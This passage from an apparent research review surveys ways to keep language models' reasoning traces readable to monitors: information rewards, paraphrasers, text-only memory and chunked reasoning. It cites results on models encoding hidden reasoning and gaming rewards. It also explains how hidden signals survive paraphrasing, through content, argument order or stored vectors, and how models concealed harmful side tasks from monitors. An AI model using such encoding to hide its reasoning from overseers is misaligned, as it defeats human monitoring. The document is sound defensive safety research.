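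This is a much stronger result than the later repair of a similar Python model, which still cheated on 26.6% of the problems and solved 48.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the repair training included no reward for solving the task, but it suggests that developers who expect trouble should use the reward from the start. The monitor's accuracy can also drop without monitor pressure. In mathematics, it fell to 31.9% when the model trained on the faulty task reward alone.

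The information reward needed careful tuning, because some models wrote degenerate text and solved fewer problems when it was too strong. With a repair stage, developers don't have to balance this reward against the task reward, and they can apply the stage to a finished model. That would suit a company that discovers a mistake late, as OpenAI did when it found that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces, although nobody has shown that a repair stage works on that kind of damage.

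### Does information amount to legibility?

The case for the method rests on the premise that a trace which predicts the output will also help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that some information about the output is necessary for this but not sufficient. If $Y$ is a property of the output that a monitor cares about, such as whether the code cheats, then

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

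The monitor needs the first term on the right, but the reward counts both terms equally. A trace could specify every variable name in a program and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. The monitor also needs much more relevant information as the required accuracy rises. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, it needs at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

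A stronger result is provable if training only adds to a trace. No property of the output then becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. But training can also delete useful text, and additions that help an ideal monitor may confuse a real one.

A more basic difficulty is that the model scores its own traces. If it can read a private code, a trace written in that code gets as much reward as one in plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this by asking a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. They ran the training five times with the information reward. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its working. In three, it left out steps or wrote mistakes that it then ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't read, and this run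 had by far the highest information score. The model's accuracy on the equations collapsed in that run, but the researchers still conclude that the reward does nothing to discourage encoded reasoning.

A simpler trick is to write the answer into the trace early, which can raise the reward only when different traces lead to different answers. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information score rose by about a quarter. They don't consider that difference meaningful, and a judge found open attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of traces. Still, the prompt changed the model's habits a great deal, and more capable models may infer such rules without one.

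Results from the three tasks with loopholes supported the premise. With the information reward, coverage rose in all three and legibility stayed near the maximum of 4, even though the reward doesn't require legible reasoning. In Lean, more than half of the traces contained the complete final output, but deleting the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy.

### Would a more capable model use readable words?

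The models probably kept using readable words because they started with them. They can easily make the output more predictable by making an English argument more explicit. They would have to learn a new code from scratch, and the penalty further discourages that. As with ordinary RL, English's advantage may weaken under much longer training, and the repair runs lasted no more than a few thousand steps.

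More capable models could find a code more easily. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learn to reason in openly illegible text more easily than in text that looks innocent. The information reward doesn't require text to look innocent, so a model can earn it with openly illegible text. A reader can see when text is illegible, and a developer could stop training when a separate legibility check begins to fail.

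A different problem arises when a model doesn't need the trace. If it can work out an answer within its layers and reaches the same answer every time, the output is predictable from the prompt alone, so the reward is close to zero whether the trace is a full explanation, a misleading one or empty. GPT-6 Astra already does a good deal of work without writing it out, and on such tasks this method would do little to reward it for writing more. Anwar and colleagues have not tested the method on any model near that level of capability.

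Anwar and colleagues suggest that calculating the reward with another model's probabilities could defend against codes, but they did not try it. A trace would then get no reward for information that the other model couldn't use. The method would be similar to tandem training, where a weaker partner has to be able to continue the reasoning. It would also lose part of its original appeal, because the model being trained could again learn to exploit the weaknesses of a particular reader.

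## Paraphrasing the reasoning so that only its plain meaning survives

A model can still earn the information reward by using a private code. To counter this, a separate model called a paraphraser rewords the reasoning while keeping its plain meaning, which should remove anything the reasoning model stored in its exact choice of words.

Researchers use paraphrasers in three ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. A paraphraser can reword each step of the reasoning before the model continues. It can also reword finished traces, which then become training examples for another model. Finally, it can serve as a test, because if a model does worse with reworded traces, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning. Most of the published evidence comes from this test, but only rewording during training would consistently push a model to keep its reasoning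 readable.

### Rewording each step before the model continues

Suppose the purchasing assistant has come to use the phrase "solid reputation" to stand for the manager's preference. It writes a short passage and stops:

> Northfield costs 804 and Easton costs 780. Northfield has a solid reputation.

The software sends the passage to a frozen paraphraser, which returns:

> Easton is cheaper at 780, against 804 for Northfield, which is well regarded.

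The software then deletes the original passage and the vectors the assistant computed while writing it, because the assistant could otherwise still draw on its own wording. If it was relying on the exact phrase "solid reputation", it can no longer do so. The assistant continues from the new passage, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer.

During RL, the reward still depends only on the final answer, but the assistant's words can now improve that answer only through their paraphrases. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains how this could prevent drift. If the assistant writes "N 744 60 overlook 804 E 780 vantage sooner N", the paraphraser will probably misread it. The assistant then has to continue from a garbled version and gets more answers wrong, so training favours text that the paraphraser understands. However, a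 cautious paraphraser might copy the odd words unchanged, which would remove this pressure.

The argument that rewording also prevents encoded reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hidden content depends on choices that the plain meaning leaves open, such as which of two synonyms to use.
2. The paraphraser makes those choices again, without regard to how the model made them.
3. Therefore little hidden content reaches the model's next step.

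Even if this argument is sound, paraphrasing doesn't make a trace faithful. A good paraphrase would repeat the assistant's false reason, faster delivery, in new words. Rewording also can't affect reasoning that the model completes within its layers.

### How much hidden information gets through

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) introduced the idea of measuring what survives a paraphrase. A program built around a language model answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewords the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the bits from the reworded version. A judge also compares the answer's quality before and after paraphrasing, since a paraphraser that ruins the answer is useless. The researchers designed the hiding methods themselves instead of waiting for a model to learn them, so that the results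 would be conservative.

They summarise the outcome as a capacity, the average number of bits that get through. A message of $n$ bits picks out one of $2^n$ possibilities. If the decoder recovers the whole message in a fraction $f$ of cases and gets a random wrong one otherwise, the capacity works out as

$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $h(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$ is the uncertainty about whether a given reading is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about the true message when the reading is wrong.

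A 4-bit message has 16 possible values. A decoder that is always right receives all 4 bits, and one that is right a sixteenth of the time does no better than chance and receives none. A decoder that is right half the time receives $4 - 1 - 1.95$, or about 1 bit. This is less than half of the message because nothing indicates which of the decoder's readings are correct.

Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity for hidden information to below 2 bits per answer. The answers were about a kilobyte long, and Roger and Greenblatt report the result as at most 3 bits per kilobyte. A small Llama 2 model's word choices in the same kind of answer carried about 615 bits per kilobyte, which is a rough ceiling on what the model could hide without changing how it normally writes. Three bits is about half a percent of that. The 3-bit figure assumes that the paraphraser sees the question and keeps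 only what is relevant to it, and that a separate check penalises odd-looking answers.

Even three bits per kilobyte can matter, because a 40-kilobyte trace (very roughly 10,000 tokens) could carry 120 bits at that rate, and one bit is enough to encode whether a later step should cheat. The average can also hide rare successes. If a 30-bit message arrives intact one time in ten and is otherwise lost, the formula gives about 2.5 bits.

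Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing long traces at many points. This should work better against hidden calculations than against hidden messages. Suppose a hidden calculation has ten steps, and each intermediate result has an independent 80% chance of surviving the next paraphrase. All ten survive only 11% of the time, whereas a message that needs to survive only one paraphrase does so 80% of the time.

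Rewording caused a modest loss of quality when Roger and Greenblatt measured it by having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword answers and GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. On 256 general instructions, rewording lowered performance by 8%. On 254 mathematics questions, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers after GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. But on the mathematics questions the judge rated only how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to continue from reworded steps.

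### Training on reworded traces and comparing the results

In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger applied the idea to a reasoning model. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried reasoning that the answers needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

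On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the two copies had very similar accuracy. Models trained with an empty trace did poorly, as did models trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Extra tokens alone therefore couldn't replace the content of the reasoning.

The paraphraser may have left part of any code intact, so a small gap doesn't rule one out. In the online discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger gives a rough bound, saying he would be very surprised if rewording had broken less than 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. If it broke at least that much, a code should have contributed at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points, whereas writing out the reasoning adds more than 50. By the same calculation, a 5-point gap in a future model would be consistent with a code that contributes up to 25 points,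 and he says such a gap would worry him a great deal. He also concedes that a small amount of visible reasoning may account for most of the 50 points, which would weaken the comparison.

Anthropic repeated the test for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026. It used 11,000 mathematical transcripts and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, with a new prompt that made it copy long passages less often. The two trained copies had very similar scores on the 2025 AIME competition. Anthropic concluded that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical traces is probably understandable to people. The version it tested was from after most of the RL but before the end of training.

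A model can pass the paraphrase test on mathematics and still leave out of its reasoning what a monitor most needs to see. In another test from the same system card, Anthropic instructed its models to complete a harmful side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The transcripts in the paraphrase test also involved no tools, so the result may not carry over to agents.

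Besides serving as a test, this procedure produces a model that writes entire traces without a paraphraser. A developer could use the procedure to clean up training data. Opus 4.6, for example, began by imitating traces from earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. Rewording such traces first could keep one generation from passing its verbal quirks to the next. This wouldn't make the finished model more expensive to run, but it also wouldn't prevent habits that the new model picks up in its own RL.

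When Roger had the paraphraser reword traces in separate chunks, with a slightly different prompt, the style became less consistent and the trained models did worse, especially the smaller ones.

### When the meaning carries the message

The argument's weakest premise is that hidden content depends on wording. The assistant could mention Northfield's reputation only when the manager prefers Northfield, and any faithful paraphrase would keep the mention because it is part of the plain meaning. The order of ideas can also carry hidden content. Five considerations can appear in 120 orders, enough to encode almost 7 bits, and a paraphraser that respects the structure of an argument will often keep the order.

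Roger concedes in the discussion that paraphrasing would not remove reasoning encoded in meaning. He guesses that current models encode reasoning in meaning as little as they do in wording.

In a February 2026 critique, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested how much of a hidden signal survives paraphrasing. They trained models to write summaries of loan applications that carried one of six kinds of signal, two each in the formatting, the wording and the content. The same model then had to decide on the loan from the summary alone. It could reach about 70% accuracy without the signal, and it reached 100% with it.

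A paraphraser with a prompt adapted from Roger's failed to remove five of the six signals. A more aggressive prompt disrupted them better but damaged information relevant to the decision in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the signal.

Some of this failure is unsurprising, since the milder prompt required the paraphraser to preserve structure and every detail. A better prompt or a more capable paraphraser could probably remove signals in formatting and wording, but neither can reliably remove a signal in the content without changing the content.

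This makes it hard to interpret a test in which both trained copies do equally well. The model may not have used a code, the paraphraser may have left the code in place, or the base model may never have learned the code from the training examples. Roger considers the last explanation unlikely for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the copy trained on original traces did almost as well as the model that wrote them.

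A large gap would be ambiguous too, because the paraphraser might have dropped real steps or used a style harder to learn. Anthropic's results are therefore reasonable evidence against heavy reliance on wording in mathematics, but weak evidence about codes in the content.

Signals in the content may at least be easier for others to read. In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the tone of an RL-trained model's summaries revealed information about the loan decision. An untrained model predicted the decision from those summaries just as well, with about 88% accuracy.

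The same researchers propose a measure that doesn't depend on a paraphraser. It compares how much a trace helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a comparable model that doesn't know the code. In a coin-tracking task, encoded traces raised the writer's accuracy by 52 points and the other model's by only about 4. The gap, as a share of the benefit to the writer, is

$$1 - \frac{4}{52} \approx 0.92$$

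A gap of zero would mean that both models benefit equally. The researchers then used RL to train a small paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the writer's answers. It almost eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the other model, in effect translating the code instead of erasing it.

This is a better goal for a paraphraser that serves a monitor, because it reveals what the code contained. It would be harder to achieve outside a toy task, because the developer has to choose a question that the hidden content helps to answer and needs the correct answers for training. The measure can also indicate a code where none exists if the comparison model is simply less capable than the writer.

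### How readily models learn to hide reasoning

The value of a paraphraser depends partly on how easily models learn to encode their reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt showed that GPT-3.5-Turbo could learn from examples to use a hidden intermediate step, which raised the share of its answers that matched the user's political views from 54% to 80%. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that penalising certain strings in the reasoning can lead a model to encode the same information instead. Schulz also cites an experiment in which two models passed hidden messages through a paraphraser after enough training against it.

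*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* found in September 2026 that models learn to hide messages far more easily than to reason inside innocent-looking text. When supervised training did teach hidden reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as teaching hidden messages. However, on one task with unusually convenient places to hide reasoning, at least one model learned to do so under every training method the researchers tried. Nobody has yet observed this kind of hidden reasoning in a production model.

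These findings support paraphrasing between steps, since hidden reasoning is already hard to learn and would also have to survive repeated paraphrasing. They are less reassuring about short hidden messages. The exceptional task is also a warning, because it left room to hide information in the content of the answer, which a faithful paraphraser would have to keep.

### A paraphraser that is capable enough but not too capable

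The extra computation is affordable, but the delay may be too long. At October 2023 prices, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's output would add 5% to the price but 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. The delay would also slow reinforcement learning.

Rewording can also lose precision. In one of Anthropic's examples, the original trace gives the sine of 30 degrees as 1/2, and the paraphrase changes this to "about" 1/2. In another, the model writes that it was making the problem too complicated and should rethink it, and the paraphrase replaces this with "This is wrong." Someone monitoring the reworded trace would think the model had found an error. The models trained on such paraphrases still did well on average.

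About 10% of the paraphrases were more than a quarter longer or shorter than the original, and Roger removed those traces from his main comparison. A paraphraser working during the reasoning would have to redo each such paraphrase or let the model continue from one that may be unreliable.

Code is even harder to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt point out that the order of two operations may carry hidden information, but checking whether they can be swapped may require a deep understanding of the program. A specific number or an unusual example can pose the same problem if the paraphraser can't produce a suitable replacement. They suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase. This would push models towards standard examples and conventional code, but it would also bring back a reward on the text, along with the risk that the model learns to satisfy the judge.

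Roger and Greenblatt want the paraphraser to be weaker than the reasoning model, so that it can't recognise a code and preserve it. But it must also understand the reasoning well enough to restate it. Roger found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to paraphrase long text, and gave up on using it. As frontier models take on harder problems, fewer weak models will be able to follow their work.

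A stronger paraphraser from the same family might share the reasoning model's habits. Anwar and colleagues found signs that models can partly decode traces encoded by another model in their family. Both of Anthropic's tests used one Claude model to reword the traces of another. Roger would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recognised and kept a code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but repeating the test with another company's model as the paraphraser would be a simple check.

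### Keeping the paraphraser in place during reinforcement learning

There is no known public account of a large-scale RL run that paraphrased the model's reasoning during training, though a developer may have tried one privately. Schulz notes that researchers have tested few of the techniques proposed for preventing encoded reasoning. The idea that paraphrasing would keep a frontier model's reasoning in plain language throughout training therefore rests on argument and small experiments.

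The closest attempt with a frontier model did not use RL. In exploratory work, Roger had each paragraph of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning reworded while the model was still writing, which seemed to distract it. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. Some of the loss from rewording may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than from removing hidden content.

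Participants in the discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* proposed ways to separate these causes. One suggested training the model to solve problems with a paraphraser repeatedly intervening, so that the model gets used to the interruptions. Roger suggested training it on traces that are divided into blocks but not reworded, and using the paraphraser only in the test.

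Paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training accustoms it to reworded text and gives it an incentive to stay in plain language, but also gives it many chances to find codes that survive that particular paraphraser. If the paraphraser is used only after training, the model has had no chance to adapt its codes, but its accuracy may drop just because the reworded text is unfamiliar.

Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it at deployment. If performance holds up, that is some evidence that the model doesn't depend on hidden content. If training without it leads to encoded reasoning, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible. Codes that exploit the first paraphraser's quirks would probably fail, but codes in the content could survive both.

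Developers could combine rewording with other defences, such as the information reward's penalty on private codes, or place the paraphraser between one model that reasons and another that answers. Before relying on either setup, they need to know what rewording does over a long RL run. A useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a paraphraser and one without, and then test both with a new paraphraser. If the copy trained with rewording is much less accurate with the new paraphraser than with the original, it has probably adapted to the original instead of learning to reason in plain language.

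## Restricting the model's memory to what it has written

A paraphraser rewords a model's reasoning but keeps all of its plain meaning. A stricter design limits how much the model can carry forward. At set points, the software deletes the question or the earlier reasoning, and the model has to continue from a short piece of text.

An ordinary transformer retains more than its text. As it processes each token, it stores vectors from every layer in a key-value cache, which it can reread whenever it produces a later token. The vectors stored for a word like "so" may hold an intermediate result that the word doesn't express. Removing this extra memory means discarding the stored vectors and having the model compute new ones from the retained text alone. Researchers call a model that works this way Markovian, after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its present state.

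### Answering without the question

The simplest version has a single cut. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought, then predicts the answer from the chain of thought without the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to do this. Their reward is

$$R = \ln \pi(a \mid c) - \ln \pi_0(a \mid c')$$

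where $a$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the trace from the model in training, and $c'$ is a trace that a frozen copy, $\pi_0$, wrote for the same question. If the correct answer has probability 0.6 after the new trace and 0.2 after the frozen copy's trace, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Training maximises the average reward. It applies the usual RL update to the traces and also adjusts the network to assign more probability to the right answer given its own traces. A KL penalty with weight 0.1 keeps the traces close to what a frozen copy of the network would produce.

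The traces were at most 50 to 150 tokens long, depending on the task. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model that could still see the question when it answered:

| Test | Before training | Answers from the trace alone | Answers from trace and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
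| MMLU (general exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The restriction lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, and nearly all of the drop comes from MMLU and GSM8K. An MMLU question can be long and detailed, and 150 tokens may not hold everything the answer depends on. The gains over the untrained model are less informative, because some of the improvement probably comes from learning to handle the format. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was struggling with the format.

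Training changed what the model wrote. Given fifteen numbers to add, the frozen copy used up its tokens on general advice about adding numbers in steps. The trained model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued to the correct total of 761, then rambled until it ran out of tokens. The method doesn't work in every case, though. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but it still solved only 0.5% of the sums.

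### Damaging the trace and lending it to other models

To test whether the answers depended on the traces, Viteri and colleagues altered the traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting off the beginning or end. Averaged over these changes, the restricted model lost 25.0 points more than the unrestricted one on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the sums, it lost slightly less than the unrestricted model. Both models needed the written running totals there, and replacing a fifth of the characters made each lose about half of its correct answers.

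Most of this follows from the design. A model that can't see the question has no other source of information when its trace is damaged, while the unrestricted model can reread the question. The test confirms that the trace affects the answer, but it can't show that the trace is honest. Suppose the purchasing assistant works under this restriction. It reads the remark about the manager, writes that Northfield is better because it delivers two days sooner, and then can no longer see the remark. The delivery time is the real reason for the last step, choosing Northfield, but the manager's preference still determined which reason the assistant wrote down.

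Viteri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. The trace has to contain enough to produce the answer, but the model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards. They consider this unlikely with short traces and a KL penalty.

They also tested whether other models could use the traces. As training went on, Llama's traces on GSM8K made the right answer more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The researchers take this as evidence against a private code, since GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated one. However, the trained traces they print for word problems and sums state the answer outright. One ends by concluding that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and GPT-2 could copy the 108 without following any of the steps.

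*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) examines this ambiguity. Complete traces often help other models, but the receiving model may be extracting the answer, building on partial reasoning, or solving the problem itself. Showing it progressively longer portions of the trace helps distinguish these cases. Roytburg and colleagues, who also used partial traces, found that a trace's usefulness to weak models predicted how well weak monitors could verify step-by-step mathematics and logic, but predicted this less well for reasoning that depended on facts.

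### Reasoning in chunks

A single cut suits problems that fit in a short trace. For longer problems, the software can repeat the cut, so that the model keeps only a short text after each stretch of work. This forces a model that reasons in text to put its progress into words at regular intervals.

The people who built these systems mainly wanted to save computation. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length. Splitting a trace of $nS$ tokens into $S$ chunks of $n$ tokens reduces that number from the order of $(nS)^2$ to $n^2S$.

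*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Delethink. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The software then clears everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model adds up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats. With five chunks, it can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without seeing more than about 8,000 at once. The model isn't told to summarise, so it has to learn through RL to put the information it needs near the end of each chunk.

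A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one trained with an uninterrupted 24,000-token trace on three mathematics competitions. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the ordinary model levelled off. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with traces averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 months for ordinary RL. Below about 30,000 tokens, the method saves no computation, because the model has to process the retained text again after each cut.

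*InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a summary at the end of each round, then start the next round from the question and that summary. The researchers taught models this format by splitting up DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and having another model summarise the pieces. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 32.9% after training on the original traces. It wrote more tokens but finished sooner on average. The benefit was smaller for larger models, and a 32-billion-parameter model lost half a point on the easier MATH500 test. Interrupting a model to prompt for summaries, without training it in the format, usually lowered accuracy a little.

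A later version adds RL. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, reward an attempt that takes $n$ rounds, out of a maximum of $\varphi$, with

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2\right)$$

If the maximum is ten rounds, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.96 after three rounds and 0.19 after ten. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 21 points, 9 more than with conventional RL, and answers to the 2025 AIME took about a third less time. The reward does not favour clear summaries over obscure ones.

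The main results of all this work concern accuracy, speed and memory. The published tests bear only indirectly on whether people can follow the texts that models write for their own later use.

### What a hand-over has to carry

Suppose the purchasing assistant has to total an order of 64 lines, and the first cut falls in the middle of line 13, which is 347 units at 26 each. A good hand-over might be:

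> Lines 1 to 12 are done and total 9,412. Line 13 is 347 × 26. I have 347 × 20 = 6,940 and still need 347 × 6. I am treating all prices as before tax.

From this the assistant can work out that line 13 comes to 6,940 + 2,082 = 9,022 and raise the total to 18,434. If a tight limit shortens the hand-over to "Line 13: 6,940, then 347 × 6", the assistant loses the running total and may redo the first twelve lines or carry on as though the total were zero. If only the last sentence of the hand-over is missing, it may start adding tax at line 13. The assistant would find it very hard to spot a mistake in the running total of 9,412, because it can no longer see the working. A monitor can still see the working if the developer keeps a copy of what the model loses.

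An experiment by Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, resembles this example but is easier, because its 64 multiplications are independent and the model mainly has to remember where it is. The software cut the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model every 2,048 tokens and let it keep at most 256:

| What the model keeps at each cut | Correct answers |
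|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens | 70.7% |
| The last 128 tokens and an untrained model's summary | 72.9% |
| The last 128 tokens and a trained model's summary | 82.2% |
| The last 128 tokens and a rule-written note of progress | 87.5% |

Forgetting helped a lot here because the small model became unreliable as its context filled with old multiplications. The content of the summary mattered too. Only 51.8% of the untrained model's summaries mentioned which problems were done, compared with 90.0% after training. In one run, the untrained model summarized the current multiplication as though it were the whole task, so the reasoning model solved it and stopped.

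The model can easily lose early decisions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the retained end of a Delethink chunk often left out the coordinate system the model had adopted and the locations of the goals. Errors can also carry over, as Cao and Xie found when they tested a related method that passes notes between complete attempts at a problem. On a number puzzle called Futoshiki, the notes carried forward a false conclusion that no solution existed.

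Training a summariser only to be brief can lower accuracy. When Cao and Xie trained one with only a length penalty, its median summary shrank to 139 tokens, and accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 48.1%, compared with 55.3% for the untrained summariser. Training with the full reward raised accuracy to 59.3%, with a median summary of 419 tokens.

To compute the full reward, Cao and Xie first record how a frozen reasoning model continues from its complete working. They then score a summary by how much less probable those continuations become when the frozen model is given the summary in place of most of the working. Because the frozen model doesn't change as the summariser improves, a summary can earn reward only through meanings that the frozen model already attaches to the words.

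The resulting summaries were more complete and more accurate. On Futoshiki, they retained 57% of relevant items, up from 33%. On mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of summary items that were missing from the original or contradicted it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%. This is useful evidence about coverage, but simple programs counted the items, and they don't measure how easily a person can read the summaries.

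### When the vectors outlast the text

A model can still use information from deleted text if the software keeps vectors that the model computed while it could see that text. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and summarise each one. The software then deletes the block but keeps the vectors computed for its summary. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 66.1% of the 2024 AIME problems this way. When the researchers had it recompute those vectors from the question and the summaries alone, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The model used the same procedure to write the summaries in both cases, so about 15 points depended on information missing from the summaries' text.

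They also planted a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a small network to read it from the stored vectors. The summary of that block had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the network recovered 60% to 70% of the digits from the summary's vectors, compared with 10% for guessing. It still recovered 23% to 27% from the vectors of the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone.

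This leak benefits efficiency, and Kontonis and colleagues present it as an advantage. But it defeats the purpose of restricting memory for oversight, because a reader who sees every word the model retains still misses part of its memory. Delethink and InftyThink avoid the leak by rebuilding the context from text. A developer who switches from MEMENTO's method to one of these may lose some accuracy, though probably less than 15 points if the model trains with text-only memory from the start.

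In the same paper, RL that rewarded only accuracy led the model to write fewer and longer blocks, and the researchers had to force each block to end at 7,000 tokens. InftyThink+ goes further and rewards the model for using fewer rounds. Both kinds of reward lengthen the stretches in which the model can use its stored vectors freely, so a developer who wants regular verbalization should fix the interval in software rather than let the model decide when to summarise.

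### Necessary text can still be private

The safety argument for these designs is that a model that can remember only what it writes has to write down its reasoning. This holds if the software also clears the vectors, but the words may still not have their ordinary meanings. In most of these systems, one network both writes and reads the text, and training changes both abilities together, so a private code can develop, as it can under the information reward. The KL penalty that Viteri and colleagues use does little to prevent this if the code consists of ordinary sentences, and Aghajohari and colleagues turned the penalty off to improve performance.

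A longer hand-over leaves more room for hidden content. Delethink's 4,000 retained tokens could hide very roughly 10,000 bits, and a 128-token summary about 300, at the rate Roger and Greenblatt estimated for a small Llama 2 model's word choices. A tight limit reduces that room but rewards packing more meaning into each token. The assistant's hand-over could shrink to "1–12: 9412; 13: 6940+347×6; ex tax", which a person can still decode, but much more training under the same limit could produce abbreviations that a person can't. Aghajohari and colleagues themselves speculate that a limited context may teach a model to use tokens that stand for broader ideas, and that it might take large-scale RL to observe this.

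Some developers explicitly ask for shorthand. MEMENTO models learn from summaries written under instructions to be "Terse, lemma-like, not literary" and to use compact symbols. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tests reasoning histories rewritten in several styles, from relaxed prose to fragments joined by semicolons. Roytburg and colleagues found that traces from the most efficient reasoning models were among the least useful to weaker models. This is only a correlation between finished models, but it suggests that economy and readability often conflict.

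Current agents already hand over written summaries when their context fills up, and some of the instructions for writing them suit oversight better than others. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction in OpenAI's Codex tool, which is to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". This gives the model a reason to be explicit, though the LLM that resumes the task may be the same model. A summary can also leave out the reasoning altogether. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes one strategy in which the software deletes all but the most recent reasoning before the summariser runs, so the summary draws mostly on the conversation and the tool calls.

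Even a clear summary can mislead the model that works from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies hand-overs in which agents state rules that their earlier work doesn't support. The purchasing assistant might turn "the manager likes Northfield" into "orders must go to Northfield". After the reset, it would have only the summary, and a monitor reading only the later reasoning would see an agent following its instructions.

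A developer could make private meanings less likely by giving the hand-over to a reader that didn't train with the writer. Cao and Xie's frozen model is one such reader, and another company's model would be stricter. The developer could also paraphrase the hand-over, which takes rewording only a few hundred tokens instead of the whole trace. To test the result, the developer could stop a long calculation halfway, before the answer appears, and give the hand-over to an unrelated model of similar ability. If that model continues about as well as the original, the text probably means what it seems to mean, at least for the calculation. The test wouldn't rule out an additional message that only the original model can read.

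## Limiting how much computation can happen between readable steps

Text-only memory controls what a model carries past each cut. Between cuts, and between one word and the next, the network still computes in vectors that people can't read. Developers can restrict this computation too, by choosing an architecture that can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something. Because the architecture sets the limit, RL can't weaken it. To set the limit, developers need a way to count the steps.

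### Counting the hidden steps

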